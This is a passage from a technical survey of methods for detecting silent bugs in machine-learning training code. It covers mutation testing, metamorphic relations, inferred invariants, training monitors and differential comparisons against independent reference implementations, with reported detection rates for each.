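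Ben Braiek and Khomh, whose tool runs many such checks, acknowledge that a program can pass all of them while its data loader pairs inputs with the wrong labels. They propose another check that makes several passes through the data and compares the loss on the first batch of each pass. It flags the loader if that loss doesn't improve, as happens when the loader creates new mismatches on every pass. A loader that makes the same mistake every time, such as shifting all labels by one class, would still pass. The check is also little help for a language model trained on each text only once.

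The test with zeroed inputs has similar limits. It can expose randomly shuffled labels, because a network trained on them should do no better on held-out data than one that sees only zeros. But labels that are shifted consistently are still predictable from the inputs, so the network easily beats the zeroed version and the test misses the bug.

### How many injected bugs the tests catch

*torchtest2* runs 18 checks in one function call, which takes about a second for a typical model. They include the four tests above and checks that the outputs are finite, that every part of the input affects the output, and that the model gives the same output twice when it is not training.

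Gwardys tested the tool by mutation testing, which means inserting known bugs and counting how many a test catches. He used 17 kinds of silent bug and 103 models from torchvision, timm and Hugging Face's transformers library, most of them small or with random starting weights. He also corrected faults in the tool while examining the results. The first version reported failures on 21 of the unmodified models, mostly because of those faults, and the corrected version reported them on 4.

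A tool corrected on a set of models may do unusually well on that set, so he then froze the code and ran it on 191 models from families that he hadn't used. He chose them with a fixed random seed before running anything. This produced 2,561 faulty models, and he compared the tool with simpler methods:

- Overfitting one batch, with the pass rule that the loss must fall by at least 10% within 100 steps.
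- A training monitor, which watches the same 100 steps for problems such as vanishing gradients, invalid numbers and weights that never change.
- The checks from torchtest, an older library from 2019, which mainly test whether every parameter changes after one step.
- A smoke test, which requires only that one training step runs and gives a finite loss.

Tools can also fail healthy models, so Gwardys counted an inserted bug as caught only when the tool failed the faulty model and passed the original. This rule lowered the training monitor's score from 61% to 48% and the older library's from 64% to 40%, because they had failed 13% and 24% of the healthy models. Overfitting one batch caught 22% of the bugs, the smoke test close to 0%, and the full set of 18 checks 78%. As a control, he inserted a change that had no effect, and the 18 checks flagged none of the 190 models that contained it.

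The share caught varies greatly with the kind of bug. The paper breaks down 15 of the 17 kinds for the held-out models:

| Injected bug | Overfitting one batch | Training monitor | All 18 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients become invalid numbers | 100% | 87% | 94% |
| Learning rate is zero | 96% | 87% | 94% |
| Loss has no link to the network | 96% | 87% | 94% |
| A layer outputs only zeros | 5% | 87% | 94% |
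| Optimizer lacks the last layer | 2% | 87% | 94% |
| Gradient stops in the middle of the network | 1% | 87% | 94% |
| Code never calls one of the layers | 0% | 87% | 94% |
| Half of the input never reaches the model | 0% | 9% | 98% |
| Training changes a frozen layer | 0% | 0% | 94% |
| Model ignores its attention mask | 0% | 0% | 84% |
| Normalization uses the current batch after training | 0% | 0% | 99% |
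| Output normalized across the batch | 0% | 3% | 72% |
| Network mixes examples in a batch | 0% | 2% | 61% |
| Starting weights ten times too large | 0% | 29% | 16% |
| Dropout stays on after training | 0% | 2% | 0% |

The values 94% and 87% appear often because of the counting rule. The 18 checks failed 6% of the healthy models and the monitor failed 13%, so bugs in those models couldn't count as caught even when they were flagged. The tool gives a warning for dropout rather than a failure, so the last row would be 70% if warnings counted. If every new or more serious warning counts, the 18 checks detected 90% of all bugs.

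Overfitting a single batch catches almost no bugs except those that stop training altogether. With other bugs, the loss still falls by at least the 10% that this version of the test required. Karpathy's stricter rule would probably catch more, so the 22% detection rate likely understates what a careful engineer would find.

In this evaluation, Gwardys tested his own tool, chose the bugs to insert, and set the monitor's alarm thresholds. Freezing the code protects against adjusting the tool to particular models, but not against choosing bugs that suit its checks.

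None of the 17 injected bugs trains the model toward wrong targets. They don't change labels, swap preference pairs, invert the sign of the loss or alter the loss mask. The attention mask in the table is a different mask, which controls which tokens the model may read. The bugs that come closest, such as a loss with no link to the network, stop learning instead of redirecting it. The 78% is therefore not an estimate of how many objective bugs the checks would catch.

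False alarms were fairly rare. The tool failed 14 of the 191 healthy held-out models in at least one of three runs with different random seeds. Gwardys judged eight of these findings correct, five wrong, and one a result of shrinking the model for the test. Three of the eight correct findings involved models from Hugging Face's library that ignored their attention masks, so padding tokens affected their predictions.

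### Real bugs

Gwardys also looked at two collections of real bugs. The first contains 28 PyTorch problems from Stack Overflow that other researchers had reproduced. Thirteen raise an error, six are questions rather than bugs, and nine are silent bugs. A test given only the model and one batch could catch just three of the silent bugs. The six it would miss include the program that shuffles inputs and labels independently.

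The tool flagged all three buggy programs and none of the corrected versions. Two of the programs had mistakes in the loss calculation. One applied softmax to a single output, which always gives 1, so the network couldn't affect its loss. The other applied softmax twice, which produced only a warning, and overfitting one batch with the 10% rule missed it. The third program rebuilt some parameters from plain numbers, so no gradient reached them.

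The second collection contains 18 silent errors that TrainCheck's developers published, and again the checks could catch only three. The others include data lost in transfers between GPUs, compiler bugs and a training loop that didn't clear old gradients. Gwardys concludes that most real silent bugs are in the code around the model, where checks on the model can't detect them. That code also prepares the labels and the loss mask.

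He rebuilt two of the three reachable errors, and the tool warned about both. In one, a programmer had meant to freeze a pretrained network and train only a new final layer, but had frozen the new layer too, so only the normalization parameters could change. When the tool tried to overfit one batch, the corrected program reached the target loss of a tenth of the starting value, but the faulty one didn't. The faulty program still passed the 10% rule because changing those few parameters was enough to lower the loss a little.

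## Testing without a known answer

A team usually doesn't know what a training program should output, but it may know how the output should change when the input changes. A metamorphic test checks for such a change, and the rule it checks is called a metamorphic relation. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives the example of a program that computes factorials. If it returns r for n, it should return r × (n + 1) for n + 1, and checking this requires no list of correct factorials. But passing the test doesn't show that r is right, because a program that always returns twice the factorial would also pass.

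A metamorphic test exposed the GCViT fault by changing one image in a batch and requiring the outputs for the others to stay the same. Each metamorphic relation has to suit the code it tests because, as *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* argues, what counts as a correct result depends on the function, its inputs and the code that calls it.

### Relations for training code

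Four relations apply to most training programs:

| Change | What a correct program does | A bug that breaks the relation |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two class labels in the data | Swaps the two outputs | Labels shifted by one class |
| Add padding to a text | Computes the same loss | Dividing the loss by all tokens, padding included |
| Split a batch and combine the gradients | Computes the same gradient | Averaging the two halves' averages |
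| Raise the reward of one sampled reply | Makes that reply more likely after a small step | An inverted reward sign |

The earlier data loader returns the next class in the order cat, dog, ship, truck, so the trained network answers "dog" for a picture of a cat. The test swaps "cat" and "dog" in the raw labels, swaps the two classes' starting weights in the final layer, and trains again. This should swap the network's answers, so it should now answer "cat" for that picture. But the loader reads "dog" and returns "ship", so the network answers "ship" and the test fails. The expected answer comes from the first run, so the test can be run without knowing what the picture shows.

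The test has to swap the labels before the faulty code runs. If it swaps the labels that the loader returns, it will miss the bug. Moving every class forward by one place, instead of swapping labels, would also miss this bug, because two shifts give the same result in either order.

Suppose the padding test adds 200 padding tokens to a text with 200 tokens that count toward the loss. A program that divides by all tokens reports half the correct loss. For the splitting test, suppose one half of a batch has 100 counted tokens with an average loss of 2.0 and the other has 300 with an average of 1.0. The correct average is 1.25, but averaging the two averages gives 1.5, and the gradient is wrong in the same way. The splitting test requires dropout to be off, and it doesn't apply to models that compare the examples in a batch with one another.

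Other relations test particular parts of a program. Wen and colleagues train for one step with a learning rate of zero and then export the model, which must match the original checkpoint bit for bit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists programs that ignore the end of an episode, so estimates of future reward carry over from one episode into the next. A test for this could change a reward in one episode and check that the previous episode's training targets stay the same.

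### Raising the reward of one answer

Suppose a model can give only two answers, A and B, and has a single parameter, θ. It gives A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Training starts at θ = 0, so p is 50%, and the model samples each answer once. As in GRPO, the update compares each reward with the average of the two, r̄. With a learning rate of 1, the new parameter is

θ + ½[(r_A − r̄)(1 − p) − (r_B − r̄)p] = θ + (r_A − r_B)/4

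The test takes this step twice from the same starting point, changing only the reward of A:

| Reward of A | Reward of B | p after a correct step | p with an inverted sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 52.5% | 47.5% |

In the correct program, raising A's reward raises A's probability from 47.5% to 52.5%. With the inverted sign, the probability falls by the same amount, so the test fails. The test takes two small updates and requires no estimate of what either probability should be.

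Some programs also divide each advantage by the spread of the rewards in the group. In a group of two, this makes the advantages +1 and −1 no matter how large the gap between the rewards is, so a test must change which answer scores higher, as this one does.

A language model needs a slightly different comparison because its replies share parameters. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two replies' log-probabilities. Raising A's reward by δ moves the parameters by an extra (ηδ/4)(g_A − g_B), where η is the learning rate. For a small step, this changes A's log-probability by

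(ηδ/4)(|g_A|² − g_A · g_B)

which can be negative if the replies are similar and B's gradient is longer. The gap between the two log-probabilities changes by (ηδ/4)|g_A − g_B|², which is never negative. The test should therefore check that the gap grows.

### Objective bugs that satisfy every relation

Many wrong objectives satisfy the same relations as the intended one. A mask that drops the end token does so whether or not the text is padded or the batch is split, so the test passes. A mask that includes the question passes for the same reason, as does a program that uses the wrong chat template throughout. Even an inverted sign on the ordinary loss passes the first three tests, because it flips the sign of both results in each comparison.

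The reward test can't detect a reward function that returns the negative of the intended score, because the test sets the reward directly and the training code responds correctly to the number it receives. To cover the reward function, the test would have to replace a wrong answer with a right one and check that the score rises, which requires someone to know which answer is right. Similarly, detecting preference pairs stored in the wrong order requires someone to know which response is better.

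A team can also write a relation that includes the missing requirement, such as that adding an end token to a reply should raise the number of tokens in the loss by one. The forum user's program and the faulty mask for GLM-5.3-Flash would both fail this test. But someone who thinks of the end token could just as easily check the mask directly.

### Experiments with inserted bugs

In *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing*, Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) measured how many inserted bugs such relations catch. They first tested a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, that reads handwritten digits. It compares images only through a similarity score. In the simplest version, this score multiplies pixels in the same position and adds the results, so rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way can't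 change it. They could therefore prove that a classifier retrained on the rearranged images must give the same outputs, and they allowed a difference of only a millionth.

A tool made about 50 small changes to the code of each of two versions of the classifier. After the researchers removed the changes that crashed the program or had no effect, the same six bugs remained in both versions. All six made the program read the label from the wrong column of the data file, so they are objective bugs. Reordering the training images exposed none of them, but rearranging the pixels exposed all six because it put a different pixel value in that column.

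The second program was a neural network that sorts color photos into ten classes. The researchers retrained it with the color channels reordered or the images rotated, and expected similar test losses. They also checked that brightening or normalizing the test images left the results unchanged. Of 459 altered versions, 16 were usable, and the tests caught eight of those. They missed all four bugs in the file that defines the network's structure.

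The retraining tests needed a tolerance. Dwarakanath and colleagues flagged a program if the standard deviation of its test loss across the variants ever exceeded 9. The correct program reached 4.8, and two of the eight bugs produced a maximum of only 9.1. The margin might be smaller on GPUs, where the results varied even with a fixed seed, so the researchers ran everything on CPUs. The 392 training runs took 163 days of computing, although they used only a tenth of the images.

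The tests caught one bug that subtracted the penalty for large weights from the loss instead of adding it. Rotating the images doesn't change that penalty, so the faulty objective satisfies the relation as well as the correct one does. The tests probably caught the bug because rewarding large weights made training erratic, and they might have missed a milder error of the same kind.

The reported total is 20 of 28 bugs, or 71%, but it counts the six label bugs twice. Counting them once gives 14 of 22, or 64%. The figure for the neural network alone is 50%.

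More recent work mostly tests the libraries that training programs run on. *Improving Deep Learning Framework Testing with Model-Level Metamorphic Testing* (Fang, 2025) introduces ModelMeta, which alters a model's structure in ways that should not change its behavior, then compares losses, gradients, memory use and running time. It found 31 new bugs, 27 of which developers confirmed. Earlier methods could not detect seven of the bugs, but all seven concerned wasted resources or slow code.

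Relations between whole runs are harder to test in reinforcement learning. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment-Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a finding that comparing average rewards misses inserted bugs because training is random. The paper instead compares the trainer's record of a run with a separate record kept by the environment, the program that the model acts in. This comparison would catch an outdated observation, which a check for invalid or out-of-range numbers would miss.

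### Rules that hold throughout a run

The requirement that those two records agree is an invariant, a rule that holds at every step of a correct run. Developers can write such rules by hand. For models that call tools, Verma recommends checking that the mask includes the model's tool calls and excludes tool results, user messages and system instructions. These rules encode part of the intended objective, but checking them depends on where the program places the end of each message. In the GLM-4.5 format, a program that assigns the stop marker to the next message satisfies all of these rules and still leaves the marker out of the loss.

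Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck to infer rules from programs that already work. It first runs a few good examples, such as a library's official tutorials, and records each call to the library and each change to the model and optimizer, along with the training step and the GPU. For large arrays it stores only a hash, a short code computed from the contents, so it can check whether two arrays are equal but can't recover their values.

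TrainCheck then proposes rules by filling in templates. One template requires two values to be equal, a second requires one event to happen during another, and a third requires calls to occur in a certain order. From these it can infer that an optimizer step must change the model's parameters, or that the program must clear old gradients before computing new ones.

Most rules hold only under certain conditions, which TrainCheck calls preconditions. For example, the program that trained the language model BLOOM-176B split most layers across several GPUs but kept a full copy of each small normalization layer on every GPU, and those copies should always match. When TrainCheck tests the rule that any two sets of parameters should be equal, 38 pairs in its examples fail for every one that passes. It then looks for conditions that separate the two groups, and finds that the passing pairs have the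 same name, are on different GPUs and are labeled as not split. It drops conditions that failing pairs also meet, such as being stored on a GPU. If no single set of conditions works, TrainCheck divides the passing pairs into smaller groups and tries again. If it still can't separate them from the failing pairs, it discards the rule.

During a new run, the tool records only what the remaining rules need and reports any case that meets a rule's preconditions but breaks the rule. This slowed five of nine test programs by 2% or less. A toy network slowed the most, taking 63% longer per step.

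### What TrainCheck catches and misses

Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them, each within one step of the fault taking effect. Its reports identified the exact cause of 10 of the 18. Detectors that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient norm for spikes, stalls or outliers together caught only two errors, both in runs where the model had stopped learning entirely.

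TrainCheck missed two bugs. In one, a trainer stopped too early because it miscalculated the total number of steps. TrainCheck doesn't track ordinary Python numbers because doing so would slow the program too much. In the other, a function saved a corrupted checkpoint. The corruption occurred in a temporary variable inside the function, and TrainCheck doesn't record those variables either.

Neither miss was an objective bug, but the 18 successes are little evidence about how well TrainCheck catches such bugs, because none of the root causes listed for them in *torchtest2* is a wrong loss mask, swapped preference pairs or an inverted reward. TrainCheck would probably miss a loss mask that leaves out the end token, because the program makes the same calls in the same order and the mask's hash doesn't show which tokens the mask keeps.

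The choice of example programs also limits the rules TrainCheck can learn. Given two earlier versions of the same program, TrainCheck detected 91% of the errors it could catch. Given five randomly chosen tutorials, it detected 76%, since the tutorials often didn't use the broken feature. If every example contains the same mistake, TrainCheck can learn the mistake as a rule.

The six new bugs came from problems that users had already reported to two libraries without knowing the cause, which TrainCheck helped find. Three of the six made training hang or raised an error, so they weren't silent by the definition used here. Another came from creating the optimizer before the library had wrapped the model for training on several GPUs. The optimizer held the old parameters, so the model didn't learn.

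On 63 programs without known bugs, the false-positive rate was below 2% when TrainCheck learned from five or six examples, and below 5% with two or three. An individual report can still contain many false alarms. For the optimizer bug, TrainCheck checked a language model using rules from a single example, a small network for graph data. It reported 100 violations, of which 52 were real. Of the others, 26 flagged the program for never calling ReLU, which the language model doesn't use, and seven came from rules that required settings specific to the example, such as a dropout rate of 0.5. Jiang and colleagues dismissed the false alarms quickly because similar ones came in groups, but a developer has to know the code well to do the same.

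### Monitors that watch for symptoms

Other tools look for signs of unhealthy training. AUTOTRAINER and DeepDiagnosis watch for problems such as vanishing or exploding gradients, and AUTOTRAINER can also try to repair them. TheDeepChecker checks the program before training, while it fits a single batch, and during the full run. Ben Braiek and Khomh, who developed it, report that it detected unstable training more accurately than Amazon's SageMaker Debugger, which applies rules to training logs.

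These tools can catch objective bugs that stall the loss, such as labels reshuffled on every pass or a loss capped too low.

But an optimizer that works well on the wrong objective produces none of these symptoms. Consider a ten-class network that starts with equal probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to its ten output scores is −0.9 for the labeled class and 0.1 for each of the others. Its length is

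√(0.9² + 9 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.95

whichever class the label names. A wrong label changes the direction of the gradient, but a monitor that measures its length sees the same value. As training continues, the network fits the wrong labels, the loss falls, and the gradients shrink as they would with correct ones.

An inverted sign also leaves the length of the first gradient unchanged. With an ordinary loss, training may soon become unstable, which a monitor can detect, but with a reward limited to a fixed range, training can remain stable. A mask that drops the end token removes only one of many terms from the gradient. The training monitor's 48% score in *torchtest2* came mostly from bugs that blocked or corrupted the gradient or the update.

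## Comparing training against an independent implementation

Metamorphic tests and inferred rules don't require a known correct answer, but a program that consistently computes the wrong loss can pass them. A differential test instead gives the same input to a second implementation and compares the results. If the results differ by more than rounding can explain, at least one program is wrong. If they agree, either both are right or both contain the same mistake, so the test is more reliable when the programs were written independently.

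### Libraries and devices

CRADLE, a tool from 2019, runs the same Keras model on several underlying libraries and looks for the layer where the results diverge. It measures the average difference between two runs after each layer. If the difference is 0.00001 after the fifth layer and 0.02 after the sixth, the sixth is the likely source, even if all later layers differ too. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2024) point out in *D3* that CRADLE and two similar tools, Audee and LEMON, test only a finished model's predictions. They never train the model, so they can't find wrong gradients or updates.

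A library can also serve as its own reference, because it usually has separate low-level code for CPUs and GPUs. Running an operation on both devices exposes mistakes in either version of that code. But both devices share the higher-level code, and a mistake there gives the same wrong result on both.

*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* suggests how much this comparison can miss. The paper introduces TransFuzz, a tool that uses language models to turn old bug reports into new tests. From each report it extracts the faulty function, the conditions that trigger the fault and a check that exposes it, then adapts the test to functions with a similar purpose. An adapted check can flag correct code. For example, one report concerned a multiplication whose result depended on the order of its factors. TransFuzz applied the same check to a function that returns the remainder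 of a division, which raised a false alarm because dividing 7 by 3 and 3 by 7 leaves different remainders. TransFuzz filtered it out by having a language model review the logic of the check.

Starting from 7,466 old bug reports, TransFuzz found 31 previously unknown silent bugs in PyTorch, 23 of them more than three years old. Comparing CPU with GPU results would have missed 30 of the 31. One function changed a global setting that it should have left alone, and did so on both devices. The comparison would also have missed a wrong gradient for hardswish, a function that networks apply between layers. A numerical check can catch this kind of error by changing the input slightly, measuring the change in the output and comparing the ratio of the two changes with the gradient.

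The 30 out of 31 miss rate for device comparisons can't be generalized to all silent bugs, because TransFuzz was designed to find bugs that existing checks can't, and earlier tools had already used the CPU–GPU comparison on the same library. Seven of the 31 were misleading messages, which have no numerical result to compare. Only a few of the 31, such as the hardswish gradient and wrong outputs from two arithmetic functions, could directly change what a model learns.

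### Many GPUs against one

Training on several GPUs requires extra code to divide the model or the data among them and combine the partial results. The same training on one GPU needs none of this code, so it can serve as the reference. Wang and colleagues' tool, D3, trains small generated models under many distributed settings and compares their predictions with those of a model trained on one device. It reports any difference greater than 0.0005 plus 0.01% of the value.

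D3 tested 77 settings in PyTorch and 24 in TensorFlow, and found 16,073 disagreements. Wang and colleagues traced them to 14 bugs. The tool also exposed seven crashes, bringing the total to 21 bugs, of which 12 were new. About half of them appear only after at least one training step, so CRADLE could not have found them.

One of the new bugs affected a multinational company's recommendation models. Each GPU averaged the gradient over its own examples, and the program should then have averaged the results across GPUs. When the program split a model's lookup tables across GPUs, it added the results instead, so with 128 GPUs the gradient was 128 times too large. After putting the models into production, the company kept training them on fewer GPUs. Moving to 64, for example, halved the gradient, but the team had tuned the learning rate for the larger gradient. No error appeared, and the models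 lost accuracy only after long training.

Two implementations can disagree without a coding mistake in either. Some networks use batch normalization, which rescales values using statistics of the current batch. When eight GPUs share a batch, each computes the statistics from its own eighth, so the result differs from a run on one GPU. Wang and colleagues count this difference as a bug. PyTorch's developers had already responded to it by adding a second version of the layer that shares the statistics across GPUs.

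Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that built TrainCheck, apply the same idea to large language models in *TTrace*. They test Megatron-LM, a widely used program for distributed training, against a trusted single-GPU version of a smaller model. TTrace gives both programs the same starting parameters and data, runs one training step, and records each component's inputs, outputs and gradients. It then reassembles the pieces from the different GPUs and compares them with the reference.

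To set a tolerance, TTrace runs the reference twice, the second time with the input changed by about the size of a rounding error. The differences show how much variation rounding should cause at each layer. A mistake in an early layer also makes later layers differ, so TTrace can give each component the same generated input in both programs. Then only the faulty component should differ.

TTrace detected all 11 known silent bugs that its developers reproduced, and found three new ones. NVIDIA, which maintains the affected software, confirmed the new ones and has fixed two. Two of the known bugs scaled the loss wrongly, and another divided the layers among the GPUs incorrectly, so the run trained a different model than intended. In two cases that the researchers plotted, the bug's error was about 100 times the bf16 rounding error.

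One of the known bugs selected the wrong token vectors when the program split the vocabulary across GPUs. The loss curve took more than 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to drift 3% from the reference. TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds, not counting the time needed to describe to it how the program divides each component. A person has to do this for every new type of model.

Comparing different settings of one framework doesn't check anything those settings share. If the data code drops the end token from the loss mask, it does so on both one GPU and eight. Wen and colleagues at Amazon point out that the same applies to the code that defines a new model.

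### Two separate training programs

Tran and Dang compared complete fine-tuning programs that share no code. One used PyTorch and Hugging Face's libraries, and the other used numbat, a framework that they had written from scratch in the language Zig. Both read the same configuration file and the same medical question-answer pairs, and neither could fall back on its own default for a setting that affects the calculation. Tran and Dang compared them at four levels, so that a failure at one level would help explain failures at the next:

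- They checked single operations against known numerical results, and the held-out loss of the model before fine-tuning. Both programs gave 3.672389.
- They compared every parameter after each program had loaded the released model.
- They compared the exact tokens that each program produced from the same record, including the point where the loss begins and where the program cuts off long texts.
- They compared the held-out loss at 42 points during training, along with the size of the gradients.

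The held-out losses differed by 0.134% on average and by at most 0.316%. The median gradient norms were 3.238 and 3.240. This agreement doesn't prove that the two models are the same, because different models can have the same average loss. But a large hidden difference becomes less likely as more quantities agree.

Tran and Dang argue that the gap between the two losses is unbiased because it changed sign 12 times in 41 steps. Independent random differences would change sign about 20 times. Successive measurements of the same run are correlated, which reduces the number of sign changes, but a small systematic difference would also reduce it. Such a difference remains possible, since the numbat loss was 0.078% lower on average. The numbat run also stopped once and resumed without the optimizer's running averages, which may have added to the gap.

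The comparison exposed 17 faults that the developers had missed while working on one program alone. Five caused failures, such as running out of memory, and others only slowed the run or affected its reports. The most damaging fault was the wrong chat format, and correcting it changed the held-out loss by 0.15. Two faults were arithmetic: one put a trainable add-on in the wrong place in the model, and the other read numbers from the wrong places in memory while computing a gradient. Correcting both changed the loss by 0.0003, about 1/500 as much.

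The average gap of 0.134% corresponds to about 0.003 at a loss of 2.16, which puts the faults in perspective:

| Difference | Held-out loss | Compared with the average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two arithmetic faults | 0.0003 | One tenth |
| Average gap between the corrected programs | 0.003 | 1 |
| Largest gap between the corrected programs | 0.007 | 2.4 times |
| Wrong chat format | 0.15 | About 50 times |

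The chat-format fault has an effect far larger than the normal gap, but the effects of the arithmetic faults are well below it. If correct runs had a standard deviation of 0.003, the earlier formula would require about 1,600 runs per version to detect a change of 0.0003. A test of the multiplication alone caught one of the two faults directly, because the correct answer is known and the test needs only a tiny tolerance. Tran and Dang also credit the comparison of whole runs with revealing both faults, which must have depended on something more sensitive than the final held-out loss, perhaps the gradients.

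Tran and Dang did not run either program with several seeds, so they don't know how much one program's results vary from run to run. The 0.134% is therefore the gap they observed, not a measured noise floor. They also used their development records to reconstruct what exposed each fault, and the order of the tests affects which one is credited. They propose putting the faults back one at a time and running every test against each.

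The value of the second program depended on how it differed from the first. Tran and Dang separate three kinds of independence:

- Separate frameworks test the arithmetic.
- Separate training loops around the same framework test the loop, the checkpoints and the way the program calls the framework.
- Separate programming languages test how the program manages memory and threads.

For the last kind, Tran and Dang called numbat from six languages. All six use the same arithmetic, so together they test it only once, but each tests its own surrounding code. They still exposed faults that no other test had found. For example, numbat stores a switch for recording gradients separately for each thread, and Go moves a running task from one thread to another, so a forward pass could start with recording on and continue with it off. They credit the variety of languages with exposing four faults, though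 by their own records the comparison of whole runs also exposed one of the four.

In a timing test over 500 updates, the numbat programs each ran slightly faster than the PyTorch version, so checking a run this way roughly doubles the compute it needs. Writing the second program would be a larger expense for most teams. Tran and Dang recommend starting with two checks that need no second training run. The first compares the loss of the unmodified model in both programs, and the second compares the tokens for a handful of records. Only the second revealed their chat-format fault.

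### References that the tested code did not produce

Wen and colleagues' system, Plumbline, compares each part of a run separately, using references that the code under test had no part in producing. Some of these are programs, but many are files or formulas:

| Part of the run | Reference | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens and loss mask | The model's official chat template and tokenizer | Every row matches exactly |
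| Loaded weights | The released checkpoint | Exact match |
| Communication between GPUs | The result that the definition of the operation gives | Exact match on every GPU |
| Loss and parameter update | A separate recalculation in higher precision | Match within rounding |
| Gradients of one step | The model's own released code | Error within four times the measured noise |
| Resumed run | The state at the moment of saving | Match bit for bit |

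Plumbline makes a false pass less likely in two ways. It fills every parameter with an invalid number before loading a checkpoint, so a parameter that the loading code skips is easy to spot. It also records a comparison as inconclusive if it can't finish.

Wen and colleagues tested 13 combinations of three training frameworks and five newly released models. They found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. Checks against a reference were the first to detect 29 of the silent problems. The whole-run stability check was the first to detect 21 problems, only one of them silent, and at least 16 of the 32 silent problems occurred in runs that passed it.

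These totals count a cause that appears in two frameworks as two problems. Nobody knows how many problems escaped every check, so 29 out of 32 isn't a detection rate. Checks that require no training come early, which gives them a better chance of finding a problem first. But the order of the checks can't explain the 16 silent problems in runs that passed the whole-run check.

The 61 problems fall into seven patterns:

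| Pattern | Problems | Silent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens or loss mask differ from the release | 12 | 11 | The mask drops the token that ends a reply |
| A layer breaks when the program splits it across GPUs, packs texts together or uses other low-level code | 14 | 6 | Some weights receive eight times their gradient |
| Failure depends on text length | 9 | 1 | Memory use grows with the square of the length |
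| Optimizer updates are lost or wrong | 7 | 4 | Rounding erases most small updates |
| Resumed state differs from the checkpoint | 5 | 5 | The optimizer loses its step count |
| Conversion changes the model | 10 | 5 | Loading transposes weight matrices |
| Jobs on several machines hang or fail to start | 4 | 0 | The first step never finishes |

Errors in the tokens or the mask were common and almost always silent. All five errors in resumed runs were also silent. By contrast, eight of the nine problems that depended on text length had visible effects, and the whole-run checks found each of the nine first.

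In the DeepSeek-V4-Flash bug, each of the eight GPUs first computes part of the gradient, g₁ to g₈. The program adds the parts so that every GPU holds the full gradient:

g = g₁ + g₂ + … + g₈

The faulty program then added the results from the eight GPUs a second time. Each GPU already held g, so the sum was 8g. The same mistake would give 2g on two GPUs and have no effect on one, so a test on a single GPU would pass. Plumbline's step check changes one documented setting at a time, including how the program splits the model, and found most problems of this kind.

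Many of these bugs were already known. Of the 61 problems, 42 have a fix or have been reported to the software's developers, but Wen and colleagues were the first to raise only eight of them. A team can run into a known bug because its framework depends on an older version of a library. Most of the 27 problems in these dependencies were in Megatron-LM or in the code that connects new models to it.

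### When implementations share a mistake

Differential testing descends from N-version programming, a method for making software reliable that Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978. Separate teams each write their own version of the same program, and the benefit depends on the versions failing independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in a 1986 experiment and, as Tran and Dang recount, found that separately written versions tend to contain the same mistakes.

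A comparison can't catch a mistake that both programs share. If each mistake in the tested program has probability q of also being in the reference, the comparison can catch at most a fraction 1 − q of the mistakes. For example, if half of the tested program's mistakes also occur in the reference, the comparison misses at least that half, and running it on more data won't help.

For training code, q can be high because developers may read the same documentation, port the same published code or use the same library. In Wen and colleagues' tests, two frameworks left out the same lookup table when they exported the trained Qwen3.8-Flash-Next model. Comparing the two exports for missing parts would have found no difference, but comparing them with the original checkpoint exposes the omission.

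Even Tran and Dang's two programs share their configuration and their data. If the configuration excludes the end token from the loss, both programs will exclude it and their losses will agree. Their losses will also agree if the medical answers in the data are wrong. The comparison tests whether each program follows the specification, but it can't test whether the specification matches what the developers wanted.

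A new model may also have no independent implementation. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had none in Hugging Face's library when Wen and colleagues tested it, so their step check could not cover its layers. They considered two substitutes, but the code that runs the finished model covers only the forward pass, and comparing different settings of the same framework leaves the shared model code untested. Sometimes a framework runs Hugging Face's own code for a model, so the step check compares that code with itself and misses any bug in it.

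### Choosing a reference

The evidence suggests a procedure for a team that wants to test its own program:

1. Decide which part is in doubt. A team that suspects its loss mask needs a reference for the mask and not for the entire run.
2. Look for a reference that isn't a program, such as the official template, the released weights, a saved state or a result that someone can work out on paper. These allow an exact comparison with no tolerance to choose.
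3. If the only reference is another program, list what the two have in common, including authors, libraries, configuration and template files. The comparison can't test anything on that list.
4. Run the reference in its simplest form. Wen and colleagues' CPU reference, for example, shares none of the framework's code for GPUs or for packing texts together.
5. Measure how much each program varies on its own and set the tolerance above that. Then insert a known fault, such as a deleted mask entry, and confirm that the comparison fails.
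6. When the programs disagree, check both against the written specification. The disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong, and the trusted program may be at fault.

A reward that a team designed itself has no official release to compare against. A colleague who hasn't seen the code can write a second scoring function from the written description, and the team can score a few hundred stored replies with both. This requires no training, and an inverted sign would be obvious because the two functions would rank the replies in opposite orders. If the description is ambiguous, the functions may disagree on particular replies, and the person who designed the reward has to say which score is right. If the description rewards the wrong behavior, the comparison won't reveal it, because both functions follow the same description. The team can still compare the tokens, the loss mask and the update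 computed from a given reward with an ordinary reference implementation.

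## How machine learning code is tested in practice

Surveys of companies and public code suggest that most machine learning projects have few automated tests, and that those tests rarely check the training objective.

### Google's ML Test Score

Breck, Cai and colleagues, in *The ML Test Score* (2017), drew on Google's experience with systems such as ad click prediction to write a list of 28 tests. The list has four groups of seven:

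| Group | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Data | Unit tests cover the code that computes the model's inputs |
| Model development | A much simpler model does not perform better |
| Infrastructure | An automatic test runs the whole process, from raw data to deployment |
| Monitoring | The training code and the code that serves users compute the same inputs from the same data |

A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the total of the weakest group of tests, so a team whose four groups total 6, 5, 4 and 0.5 points scores 0.5. A score of 0 means a research project, a score between 2 and 3 means "reasonably tested", and anything above 5 is exceptional. Oddly, a team that runs all 28 tests by hand and documents the results gets 3.5 points, which the scale describes as strong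 automated testing.

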